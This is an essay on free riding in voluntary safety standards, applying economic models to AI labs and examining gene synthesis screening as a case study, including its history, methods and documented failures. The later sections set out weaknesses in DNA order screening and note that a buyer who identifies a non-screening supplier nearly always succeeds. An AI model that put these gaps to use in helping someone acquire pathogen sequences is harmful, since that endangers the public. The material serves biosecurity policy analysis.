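# Can voluntary safety and provenance standards among AI labs survive a single defector?

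## What one defector can break

A voluntary standard is a safeguard that competing firms agree to apply although no law requires it. For example, companies that make DNA to order check each order and customer before they ship, and liquor companies once kept their advertisements off television. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, have made similar promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, or to put a provenance mark on its output that shows where a picture or text came from.

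A voluntary safeguard means expense, delay or lost customers for each firm, while much of the benefit goes to others, including rivals. A firm that drops the safeguard while its rivals keep it avoids these losses and still enjoys most of the benefit. This is free riding, and the worry is that one free rider may be enough to undo a voluntary standard. Few firms work at the frontier of AI, so a single one is a sizeable part of the industry.

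One defector can undo a voluntary standard in two ways. The other members may stop applying it, which ends the agreement. Or they may keep applying it, but the harm they hoped to prevent happens anyway through the one firm that doesn't. Protection can also outlast the agreement. After a code lapses, firms may still do most of what it required because their insurers or largest customers insist.

A defector is any firm that does not apply the standard. It may be a leaver, a cheat or an outsider. A leaver quits openly, so the others can respond. A cheat stays a member but does not comply, so the agreement can look healthy while the protection shrinks. An outsider never joined. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws a similar line between "free riders" outside a scheme and "laggards" inside it. Lenox also describes the "loner", a firm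 that stays out but cleans up its operations anyway, and so is not a defector as defined here.

Leaving and cheating also call for different remedies. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) points out that a norm of keeping promises may hold states to the treaties they sign, but no norm obliges them to sign. Much the same is true of companies. A lab has to explain itself if it breaks a public promise, but not if it never made one.

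### Free riding and small numbers

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic account of why free riding gets worse as groups grow. A member will pay for a common good alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the full cost. If a safeguard costs 10 and is worth 24 to the whole industry, a firm that captures more than 10/24 of the benefit, about 42 per cent, will pay for it whatever the others do. In an industry of six equal firms, each captures 17 per cent, and in an industry of a hundred, 1 per cent.

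Olson accordingly sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, so it will probably appear without any agreement. In a "latent" group, there are so many members that nobody notices when one stops contributing, and only "selective incentives", penalties or rewards that reach members individually, will get anything done. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would provide the good alone, but everybody notices a defection. A handful of large AI labs looks most like this third type, for which Olson found no settled answer. If one member stops contributing, the burden on the rest rises noticeably and they may stop too. The first member can foresee this, and Olson wrote that "He might; or he might not" keep contributing as a result.

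Small numbers also help because fewer parties are easier to bring together and keep informed. Part of Olson's evidence was a count of subgroups inside a bank, where those that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. That setting is rather remote from industry, and the count may be better evidence about meetings than about markets.

Olson's optimism about small groups also needs correcting when the members are rivals. Firms that lobby together for a lower tax lose nothing when a firm that did not help also benefits. But when firms collude to raise prices, a firm outside the cartel can expand its sales at the higher price and take the whole gain. Colluding firms therefore usually need every seller to take part, and a lone holdout can demand most of the profit for joining. A safety standard partly resembles both cases. Every firm benefits from fewer disasters, but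 a defector that releases its product sooner or sells it for less takes customers from those that comply.

### When one firm's effort counts for more than another's

Olson's arithmetic relies on contributions adding up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that many do not. For a weakest-link safeguard, the protection equals the smallest contribution. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several groups seek a discovery that all can use once one of them makes it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the difference with city walls. If the defence depends on the total work put into one wall, efforts add up. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, the defence depends on the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

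Hirshleifer showed that free riding causes a smaller shortfall in weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, than in goods where contributions add up. The shortfall is largest in best-shot goods, which depend only on the largest contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong confirmation. A lab can't free ride on a weakest-link safeguard because the safeguard fails without that lab's contribution. Suppose six labs each pay 10 for a safeguard that is worth 24 to each of them if all six apply it, and nothing if even one does not. If all six take part, each nets 14. A lab that drops out saves 10 but loses 24.

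If six labs each pay 10 for a protection they value at 24, and it fails when any one of them drops out, no lab gains by leaving. But suppose one lab values the protection at only 8. That lab gains by dropping out, the protection falls to zero for everyone, and the other five no longer have a reason to pay. Varian's general result is that the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system. He adds that such systems become less reliable as more participants with differing costs join, since each newcomer may have the lowest ratio.

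In this case, an agreement is needed mainly to assure each lab that the others will act, and less to curb the temptation to defect. Varian shows that equal efforts at many levels, including zero, can all be stable because each participant matches the lowest effort among the others. A lab that acts first and publicly can provide some of the assurance the others need.

Real safeguards are often partly weakest-link and partly additive. Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link safeguard against a buyer who will try every supplier, but closer to an additive one against a buyer who gives up after the first refusal. The difference depends on coverage, the share of the market that screens.

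### Six labs and one safeguard

The additive case is the one where free riding is profitable, and a small example shows how far it can go. Six labs can each pay 10 for a safeguard, and each safeguard in operation is worth 4 to every lab, including the one that pays for it. No lab would pay alone, since it would spend 10 to get 4. If all six pay, each receives 24 and nets 14. The first two columns of results below show what members and outsiders net as participation falls. The last two also account for lost business.

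| Labs applying the safeguard | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Each member nets, with lost business | Each outsider nets, with lost business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | – | 14 | – |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | −1 | 15 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | −6 | 10 |

A lab that leaves alone gives up its own safeguard, worth 4 to it, but saves 10, so its net gain rises from 14 to 20. The five remaining labs each lose 4 but still net 10, which is better than the zero they would get if they all stopped. One defector therefore removes only a sixth of the protection and does not break this agreement. But every other lab faces the same choice. A second lab can leave and net 16 instead of 10, and a third can net 12 instead of 6.

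The departures stop once three labs remain, each still netting 2. If one more left, the other two would each lose 2 by carrying on, so they would drop the safeguard and the lab that left would get nothing. No member therefore gains by leaving, and no outsider gains by joining, since its net would fall from 12 to 6. Barrett calls such an arrangement self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already studied treaties of this type, which no third party can enforce. In the simple 1998 version, the size of the stable group is the first whole number above cost divided by benefit. Here that ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, so the group has three members. The six labs together net 42, half of the 84 they had with everyone in, and the three that keep the safeguard net far less than the three that left.

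The six labs cannot prevent the first departure by vowing to stop altogether if anyone leaves. If the other five did stop, the leaver would get 0 instead of 20. But once a lab has left, the other five net 10 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would continue, and the leaver knows it. Barrett's core argument is that a threat deters only if those who made it would still want to carry it out afterwards, and in a large group they usually would not.

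His gloomy general conclusion is that, in this model, agreements among many parties enforce themselves when their members gain little from them. If the safeguard cost 22 instead of 10, all six labs would be indispensable, because five would lose 2 each by continuing without the sixth. Nobody would leave, so full membership would hold without any outside help, but each lab would net only 2.

If outsiders also compete with members, each outsider takes 1 in business from every member by shipping faster or charging less. With three members and three outsiders, each member receives 12, pays 10 and loses 3, which leaves it worse off than if no lab had joined. The smallest viable group therefore rises from three to four. Oddly, competition keeps one more lab inside, because a third departure would now end the agreement. It also makes leaving far more attractive at the start, when the first lab to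 leave nets 25, compared with 14 for staying.

A large enough penalty on outsiders removes the incentive to defect. In the basic example, a lab that is out rather than in saves 10 and forgoes 4, so it always gains 6 as long as the others carry on. Any penalty above 6 makes staying the better choice at every group size, so all six labs remain and any outsider would want to join. Where outsiders also take business, the penalty has to exceed 11. Barrett credits this mechanism with the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which restricts trade between parties and non-parties. He was less sure that it would transfer, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

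### What the example leaves out

Actual agreements are often larger than this kind of arithmetic allows. Harstad (2024) notes in *On International Cooperation*, a review of climate treaty theory, that in a common version of the model, where members also choose how much to contribute, at most three countries ever join. Economists have called the mismatch with real treaties a paradox. It is presumably due in part to what the simple model omits.

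The example omits repeated dealings. If the six labs face the same choice every year and all stop for good after the first defection, a leaver gets 20 once and nothing afterwards, against 14 every year for staying. It will stay as long as it values next year's money at 30 per cent or more of this year's, a condition that is easy to meet. But Barrett's objection applies again, because after a defection the labs would have every reason to forgive and start again. He considers a milder punishment, in which the offender pays for the safeguard for one round while the others do not. Among six labs, each punisher would net 4 in that round, compared with 14 from immediate forgiveness, so they would not punish. Among three, punishing would net 4 and forgiving 2, so they would. In this example, repetition alone cannot sustain cooperation among more than three labs.

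Foresight might keep a lab from leaving. Harstad describes models in which a lab considering leaving takes into account the exits that would follow its own. If the first of the six labs to consider leaving expects others to follow until only three remain, it compares the 14 it gets by staying with the 12 it would end up with, rather than the 20 it would get if no one followed, and it stays. This works only where competition is mild. If the labs that stay lose business to those that leave, the exits stop when four remain, and the first leaver ends up with 20, so it leaves.

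The example also assumes that everyone can see who complies. On that assumption, Barrett argues that an agreement which deters leaving also deters cheating, because a cheat can do nothing worse than it would have done as a leaver. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably the harder problem, because the other members keep contributing until they notice the cheating. Harstad seems to me closer to the truth for safeguards that a company applies internally. A hidden cheat among the six labs nets 20 without setting off a slide. Under Harstad's formula for imperfect detection, a lab that values next year's money at half of this year's, and expects cooperation to end for good if the others find out, will comply only if they have at least a 43 per cent chance of noticing.

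Firms in an industry often share a single reputation. Lenox argues that regulators, activists and customers seldom know enough to tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one company damages all of them. This gives the firms with the most to lose a reason to keep a standard going despite free riders. It also makes free riding more attractive, because outsiders benefit from the reputation that members maintain. If the public could tell members from non-members, membership would improve a firm's own reputation, and a benefit worth more than 6 to each member would have the same effect as the penalty. But a label with no checks behind it attracts the firms that most need one, as the chemical industry found.

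Firms are not equal, so which firm defects may matter more than how many do. Olson noticed a "surprising tendency" for small members to exploit large ones. The largest member has the biggest stake, contributes the most and cannot plausibly threaten to stop. Lenox therefore expects a scheme to survive without small firms but collapse if its leading members leave.

Barrett cautions against applying his results about states to companies. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can sign contracts that courts will enforce, so their agreements don't need to be self-enforcing. The caution is fair, but it applies less to a public pledge or a trade association's code that no member could enforce in court.

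### Where a penalty could come from

Members of a voluntary scheme would struggle to impose the penalty that the six labs need. Lenox points out that a firm can escape a scheme's own punishments by leaving it, and that American antitrust law forbids firms to organise a boycott or jointly raise a competitor's prices. Something else has to penalise defection or make it less rewarding. Four supports could do this, and the industries that have tried voluntary standards had them to very different degrees.

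The less a safeguard costs, the smaller the penalty needed to keep labs from leaving. If the safeguard in the example cost 5 instead of 10, a lab would gain only 1 by leaving, and a mild embarrassment might outweigh that. Without any penalty, though, the group would still shrink to two. Each lab would apply the safeguard regardless of the others only if it cost less than 4, which is its value to the lab that applies it. Barrett thinks something similar helped the ozone treaty, because the industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning the chemicals that each would have wanted to do so alone.

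Visible compliance exposes cheats and lets customers reward the firms that comply. The management scholar Andrew King, who studied industry codes with Lenox, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that codes need transparent information, third-party verification, credible sanctions, and outsiders who understand what they are looking at. In the six-lab example, everybody already sees who has left, so visibility without consequences would change little.

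Gatekeepers can penalize defectors. A gatekeeper is a firm or body outside the agreement, such as an insurer, a broadcaster, a platform or a large customer, that can refuse to deal with those who do not comply. It can refuse firms that left the scheme or never joined, which the scheme's own rules do not cover. One customer's decision about its own suppliers is also not a boycott by their competitors. For the refusal to work, the defector must lose more from it than it saves by not complying, and must have no easy way around it.

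A regulatory backstop is a law, a regulator or a credible threat of one that stands behind the standard. Lenox regards the wish to forestall regulation as the most obvious reason industries adopt standards. But the threat is weaker support for a standard if the regulation would apply to every firm alike, because avoiding it is then a common benefit on which a firm can free ride. A backstop works like the penalty in the example only if it singles out the firm that fell short. Varian reaches a related result for weakest-link systems, where making a participant pay for any failure, however careful it has been, does not in general produce the right level of care. A court has to set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who did not meet it.

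## Gene synthesis: how competing firms came to share a screening rule

Leading companies that make DNA to order have shared a voluntary screening rule since 2009, although some competitors have never joined. They build genes and other stretches of DNA from chemicals instead of copying them from a living organism. A researcher orders a sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it by express mail. Laboratories use these genes to study cells and develop vaccines. Some 50 companies, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, sold gene-length DNA in 2010, according to Jonathan Tucker's article that year in Issues in Science and Technology, *Double-Edged DNA*. A much larger trade supplies oligonucleotides, short single strands of DNA for everyday laboratory work.

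The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, so a buyer of DNA might be able to make a virus without obtaining a sample. In 2002, scientists in New York State built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. Other teams recreated the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS virus in 2008. In 2018, Canadian researchers published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A single fragment of such a virus is generally harmless, and turning fragments into a working pathogen takes skill. Experts still disagree about how much mail-order DNA adds to the danger, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Some think the main barrier is hands-on laboratory knowledge, and others point out that there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen.

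### What a company checks

Screening starts with the ordered DNA sequence. In the "best match" method, software searches a large public database for the closest match to each stretch of the sequence and flags the order if that match comes from a regulated pathogen. The software also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode, since a buyer can change many letters of a gene and still get the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so each of the two strands has three possible starting points, and a thorough check covers all six translations. Many flags are false alarms because pathogens share routine "housekeeping" genes with harmless microbes.

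The company also checks the customer. It confirms the buyer's identity and institution, consults government lists of prohibited parties and looks for warning signs, such as a post office box in place of a street address. If either check finds a concern, a trained employee decides whether the match is real and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. The employee may read the customer's publications or call the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The company then fills or refuses the order and keeps the records, which investigators can search later.

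In a typical screening case from July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company in Washington State, for 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron's reviewers found that the laboratory wanted two genes for the virus's coat, presumably to develop a vaccine, and the company filled the order. Tucker wrote that Blue Heron had flagged many pathogen sequences by then but had not yet found a customer with bad intentions. A company therefore spends most of its screening effort on legitimate scientists and can't easily show that it has prevented anything.

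### From a smallpox fragment to two rival codes

Blue Heron began screening sequences after the anthrax attacks of 2001. By the middle of the decade many other suppliers were screening too, each in its own way, though a few refused. In June 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. Scientists had advised him on how to keep the fragment harmless. Many companies did not screen orders that short, and some did not screen at all. Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably took the story as a warning that a real misuse would damage the whole industry.

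The companies also had reason to fear clumsy legislation. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The legal definition covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine. A company could have committed a felony by filling an innocent order. In the summer of 2006, Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their screening and lobby for better-drafted rules. They agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the group depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive for lack of staff, not because a member defected.

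Five German firms formed the International Association Synthetic Biology in April 2007. By mid-2008 they had drafted a code of conduct under which software would find matches and a human expert, whose time was the expensive part of screening, would assess them. In the summer of 2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed screening without the expert. Their software would compare each order with a predefined, regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. This was faster and cheaper, but it would miss anything not on the list.

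A September 2009 report in *Nature*, excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands*, described the dispute as a "standards war". Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the German association's code, told *Nature* that one company with a lower standard could lead the rest to lower theirs, and called the contest "a race to the bottom". His worry was reasonable, because the two firms proposing to cut the cost of screening were the biggest sellers in the market. They withdrew the proposal that month, after other companies objected that it was weaker than the screening many of them already did.

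The association completed its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the association's five members pledged to adopt the code while other companies hesitated. GeneArt and Blue Heron said that their existing practice differed little from the code. John Mulligan of Blue Heron predicted that the companies "might not all sign the same document" but would end up doing the same thing.

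His prediction came true within about two weeks, when GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and its Harmonized Screening Protocol on 19 November. The protocol was much stricter than GeneArt and DNA2.0's summer proposal because it included the human review they had tried to remove. Tucker found only minor differences between the protocol and the German association's code.

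The remaining disagreement was about control. Any interested firm could help draft the association's code, whereas the five large firms wrote their protocol in secret and allowed only themselves and later members to change it. GeneArt and Blue Heron had declined to sign the association's code because it left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. The large firms were apparently willing to pay for strict screening as long as they wrote the rules. Their agreement also removed much of the danger that Maurer had described, because the firms best placed to lower the standard had now committed to it.

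### The 2010 US guidance

Eight days after the consortium's announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance on screening. The government had chosen voluntary guidance partly because it was easier to revise than regulations as the science changed, and partly to avoid putting American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad. In the final version of October 2010, the department asked companies to verify every customer, look for warning signs and screen every order of double-stranded DNA. The screening had to be able to catch a dangerous stretch of 200 letters inside a longer order. If follow-up did not resolve a concern, the company was to contact the FBI. The department also advised companies to keep records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting certain biological weapons offences.

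The guidance could have led firms to compete on cost again. It relied on best match and covered only pathogens already subject to US controls, which left out the SARS virus, for example. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that preferred cheap methods would adopt the government's weaker test and that competitors would have to follow. The department still kept best match, and it turned down requests for a longer list because it saw no objective way to decide which other sequences were dangerous.

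*Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) found that the consortium's procedures still exceeded the government's guidance seven years later. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023, nearly all of them connected with the consortium. Only six of the members used the 200-letter minimum. The others screened every order or set a minimum of between 20 and 60 letters. Some were probably anticipating the department's revised guidance, published that October, which lowered the recommended minimum to 50 letters and added RNA and single-stranded DNA.

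### The protocol and the rules for joining

The consortium's protocol has five components. The first is a sequence check, in which members compare every gene order in full, and the proteins it could encode, with a shared Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one large public database. A human expert reviews each possible match to a pathogen or toxin and accepts the order, asks for more customer checks or rejects it. The second is a customer check, in which members establish who is buying and, if the order includes genes from tightly regulated pathogens, ask for the intended use. Third, members keep all screening, customer and order records for at least eight years. Fourth, they reserve the right to refuse an order and report it to the authorities. Fifth, they agree to obey the laws on possessing, transporting and exporting what they make.

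The shared database was unfinished in 2009, so members began with their own databases. By the second version of the protocol, in 2017, the shared database was in use and the consortium had committed to updating it every year. Members also agreed to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions, and to refuse any sequence whose best match was smallpox. A 2020 revision recommended screening pools of oligonucleotides, which a buyer could assemble into a longer gene. The third version, in September 2024, brought the protocol closer to the new US guidance and barred members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that do not identify the final user.

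A company that wants to join has to show that it can screen. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes a set of test sequences for applicants and help for those still building their systems. Diggans and Leproust both worked for Twist Bioscience, a member. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022) noted that members are not tested again after admission, and Kane and Parker confirmed this in 2024.

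Without retesting, a firm could cheat or its screening could get worse without anyone noticing. Seven of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed checked their own screening at regular or random intervals. Several others thought this unnecessary because they had automated the process or because people reviewed the flagged orders. But the only screening errors that such a review can reveal are false alarms, because reviewers never see the dangerous orders that the software misses. Exposing that gap would take a test purchase or a deliberate attack on the system.

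Members can also warn each other about suspicious orders, so that a buyer refused by one company cannot simply go to the next. Members rarely send such warnings. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, nobody knows whether this is because suspicious orders are rare or because competitors dislike sharing information about customers.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The consortium had five members in 2009, 11 in 2017 and 23 in 2022. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, counts 36. Throughout this growth, writers have put its share of the industry at about 80 per cent.

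The 80 per cent figure comes from the founders' own announcement, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. It put the five companies at approximately 80 per cent of global gene synthesis *capacity*, meaning what their plants could make, and gave no calculation. Journalists soon applied the figure to other measures. The day after the announcement, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gave the five firms an 80 per cent share of the market. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reported that they produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. In 2017, DiEuliis and colleagues repeated the market-share figure for a group of 11.

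People have probably repeated the founders' estimate of 80 per cent without measuring the consortium's share again. A consortium can grow sevenfold and keep the same share if the firms outside it grow equally fast, but it would be quite a coincidence for the share to come out at 80 per cent each time. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* reproduces a later description in which the consortium has grown since 2009 "to represent approximately 80%", the same figure it started with.

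Even an accurate figure for capacity would not measure coverage, the share of DNA orders that are screened. It leaves out outsiders that screen voluntarily, which would raise coverage. It also concerns gene-length DNA, while the companies that Kane and Parker interviewed mostly did not screen oligonucleotides. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium thought most synthetic DNA probably came from companies that screen, but said the actual percentage was unknown.

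### Why members stayed

Tucker argued in 2010 that gene synthesis companies had little reason to defect. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, so a company that dropped it could not undercut its competitors by much. It also could not survive on suspicious customers, since orders for pathogen sequences of any kind made up only about 1 per cent of the market. When a safeguard is that cheap, a modest penalty is enough to keep firms from defecting, as in the example of the six labs.

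The firms wanted a common rule partly because they were concerned about the industry's reputation. Ralf Wagner, then head of GeneArt, said at the launch that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record". But firms that didn't join would benefit from that record too, so members needed an advantage that outsiders didn't get.

Large customers offered one such advantage. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to screen in 2010, and Tucker expected such buyers to gain influence as competition reduced the number of suppliers. Maurer remarked that compliance is not voluntary if companies cannot compete without it. It is unclear how many buyers insisted on screening, and AstraZeneca is the only one Tucker names. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium wrote in 2022 that no incentives to screen existed in the United States. That goes too far, given the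 legal risks of not screening, but the consortium would probably not have written it if most customers had been asking for screening.

The US government could have enforced screening more effectively than anyone else, because federally funded researchers buy much of the country's synthetic DNA. It had discussed making screening a condition of research funding since 2006, but had no such rule in force as of June 2026.

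Fear of liability probably did more. DiEuliis and colleagues write that the founders came together while unsure whether courts would hold them responsible if someone used their products in a weapon. The 2010 guidance reduced that uncertainty. A company could now argue that it had taken reasonable care, but only if it had followed the guidance. This is close to the rule of due care that Varian favoured. The threat of liability is limited, though, because a victim would have to trace the DNA in a weapon back to the company that sold it.

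In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer (2012) model such agreements economically and add another fear besides liability. After a disaster, governments might regulate so heavily that the companies' customers could no longer use the technology profitably, which would shrink the market for DNA. Unlike a lawsuit, that loss would also hurt firms that had been careful.

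Export law applies to each company separately. A supplier needs a licence to send certain pathogen sequences abroad, and US law also restricts who may possess some of them at home. A company cannot reliably obey these laws without knowing what its customers have ordered. Kane and Parker found that a large proportion of flagged sequences were not necessarily dangerous but needed an import or export licence. An exporter that left the consortium would therefore still have to do much of the checking, so it would save only part of the cost of screening. This may be the most dependable reason for a large international supplier to stay, but it matters less to a company that sells only at home.

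Members can also use the Regulated Pathogen Database instead of compiling their own, and they learn from one another how to deal with changing rules. Free software has lowered the cost of screening further. Many companies use BLAST, a public tool for comparing sequences. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, offers free automated screening that keeps customers' orders encrypted. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, founded in 2024, provides another free program. The two newer tools came too late to explain why the founding members stayed, but they make it easier for small companies to start screening.

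The same conditions appear in other industries. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found that self-governance has been rare. It is more likely when the risk is obvious, the industry is small, the government seems ready to step in, and gatekeepers and respected scientists support it. The gene synthesis industry of 2009 met at least the first three conditions.

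### Falling prices

Tucker's claim that screening was cheap has become harder to defend, because the price of synthetic DNA fell steadily while the cost of having a trained person investigate a flag did not. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium cites a 2015 estimate that companies flag about 5 per cent of orders. A milder flag takes one to two hours to resolve, and a serious one takes several. At two hours per flag, that averages six minutes of work per order. If that work costs $60 an hour, it adds $6 to each order, which is 1 per cent of a $600 order but 10 per cent of a $60 one.

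By 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues were warning that companies which screen "risk becoming uncompetitive", the opposite of what Tucker had concluded seven years earlier. Members nevertheless seem to have accepted the cost. Most of the established members that Kane and Parker interviewed noticed it, but many of these considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of supplying a dangerous sequence. Seven organisations passed at least part of their screening or licensing costs on to customers. The firms interviewed were probably among the more conscientious, since only 18 of the 56 organisations approached took part, and those with poor practices had good reason to decline.

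Membership has more than tripled since the 2017 warning, and in their history, Epstein and colleagues mention no company that left the consortium because of cost. Falling prices may matter more for companies that haven't joined yet. A member has already built its screening system and trained its staff, while a newcomer has to pay for both before it can compete. Diggans and Leproust wrote that for companies with thin margins or few orders, the economics "strongly dis-incentivize screening", even with the consortium's help.

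## Gene synthesis: what the firms that do not screen cost

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether a stranger could buy the DNA of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The team's leader, Kevin Esvelt, told the US Senate in his testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), that the fragments were enough to make the virus three times over and that the buyer had no ties to influenza research.

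Thirteen of the 38 companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Twelve of those 13 shipped, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024). By subtraction, 24 of the 25 nonmembers also shipped. The buyer was therefore almost as successful with members as with nonmembers. Only one of the 38 companies detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

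So a buyer in 2023 hardly needed to look for a firm outside the consortium. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the purchases were surprisingly easy, even from companies that check orders. It is unclear from the count whether the 12 members skipped the checks or ran them and their software or staff missed the danger. The consortium could not tell either, because it did not retest its members.

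Industry figures and biosecurity specialists argued over the test, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an Institute for Progress essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls its methodology "hotly debated". The companies had a partial defence. They broke no law by shipping, and Esvelt himself told the Senate that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. The buyers were also specialists in biosecurity, so the result is probably better evidence about skilled adversaries than about ordinary ones. Skilled adversaries are, however, the most important ones for screening to stop.

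The Sentinel Bio staff report that three other studies confirmed that screening across the industry was too weak to stop a determined buyer. They worked on one of the studies with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and reviewed evidence from the other two, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has published the studies, partly to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, so outsiders can't check this summary, which comes from people who fund work on better screening. In 2025 the same staff bought a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome, and the supplier sent it to their shared office without asking any questions.

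### Can partial coverage protect anyone?

Many people in the industry treat screening as a safeguard that is only as strong as its weakest provider. Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens. He wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work".

The IFP essay rejects this view. It points out that, besides blocking orders, screening can deter people from placing them and leave a record that leads investigators to those who try. Both effects depend on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, which the essay calls strategic ambiguity.

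The essay's analogy is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that American police used from the 1980s to find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars, so even a small risk per car adds up, whereas someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once. The essay's own model also gives no reason to expect much from 2 per cent coverage.

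Sentinel Bio built that model in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert. It follows a would-be attacker through a chain of events, each with its own probability:

1. Before ordering, the attacker may give up out of fear, or the police may intervene.
2. An attacker who goes ahead chooses a supplier. The attacker gets the DNA by identifying a supplier that does not screen, by hitting on one by luck, or by ordering from a supplier whose screening fails.
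3. A supplier that catches the order may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who has failed, but whom nobody has arrested or discouraged, can try again.

Casagrande and the Sentinel Bio staff found that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent barely affects an attacker who can try elsewhere. Protection improves quickly only once that share passes 50 to 60 per cent. They set a target of more than 80 per cent by 2030, and they also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They accept that some risk would remain even at 90 per cent.

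In a simplified model, 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders, each screening supplier catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and half of the buyers caught on any attempt give up. A buyer who picks suppliers at random is caught on 72 per cent of attempts (0.8 × 0.9) and succeeds on the other 28 per cent. Half of the caught buyers, or 36 per cent of the original number, try again. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 44 per cent. If only 40 per cent of suppliers screened, it would be about 78 per cent.

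The last column of the table replaces the 90 per cent figure with one in 13, the rate at which consortium members held back in the MIT test.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if screening catches 90% of dangerous orders | Buyer succeeds if screening catches 1 in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 78% | 98% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 80% | 44% | 97% |
| 100% | 18% | 96% |

With good screening, each further step in coverage helps more than the one before. The improvement is more gradual than in the full model, perhaps because this version leaves out people who never order for fear of getting caught. With screening as poor as the MIT test found, even universal participation would hardly matter, so recruiting outsiders is close to pointless until members improve their own checks.

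These figures assume that buyers do not know which suppliers screen. A buyer who can identify one supplier that does not screen will succeed almost every time, whatever the coverage. If half of all buyers had that knowledge, the average chance of success across all buyers at 80 per cent coverage would rise from 44 to 72 per cent.

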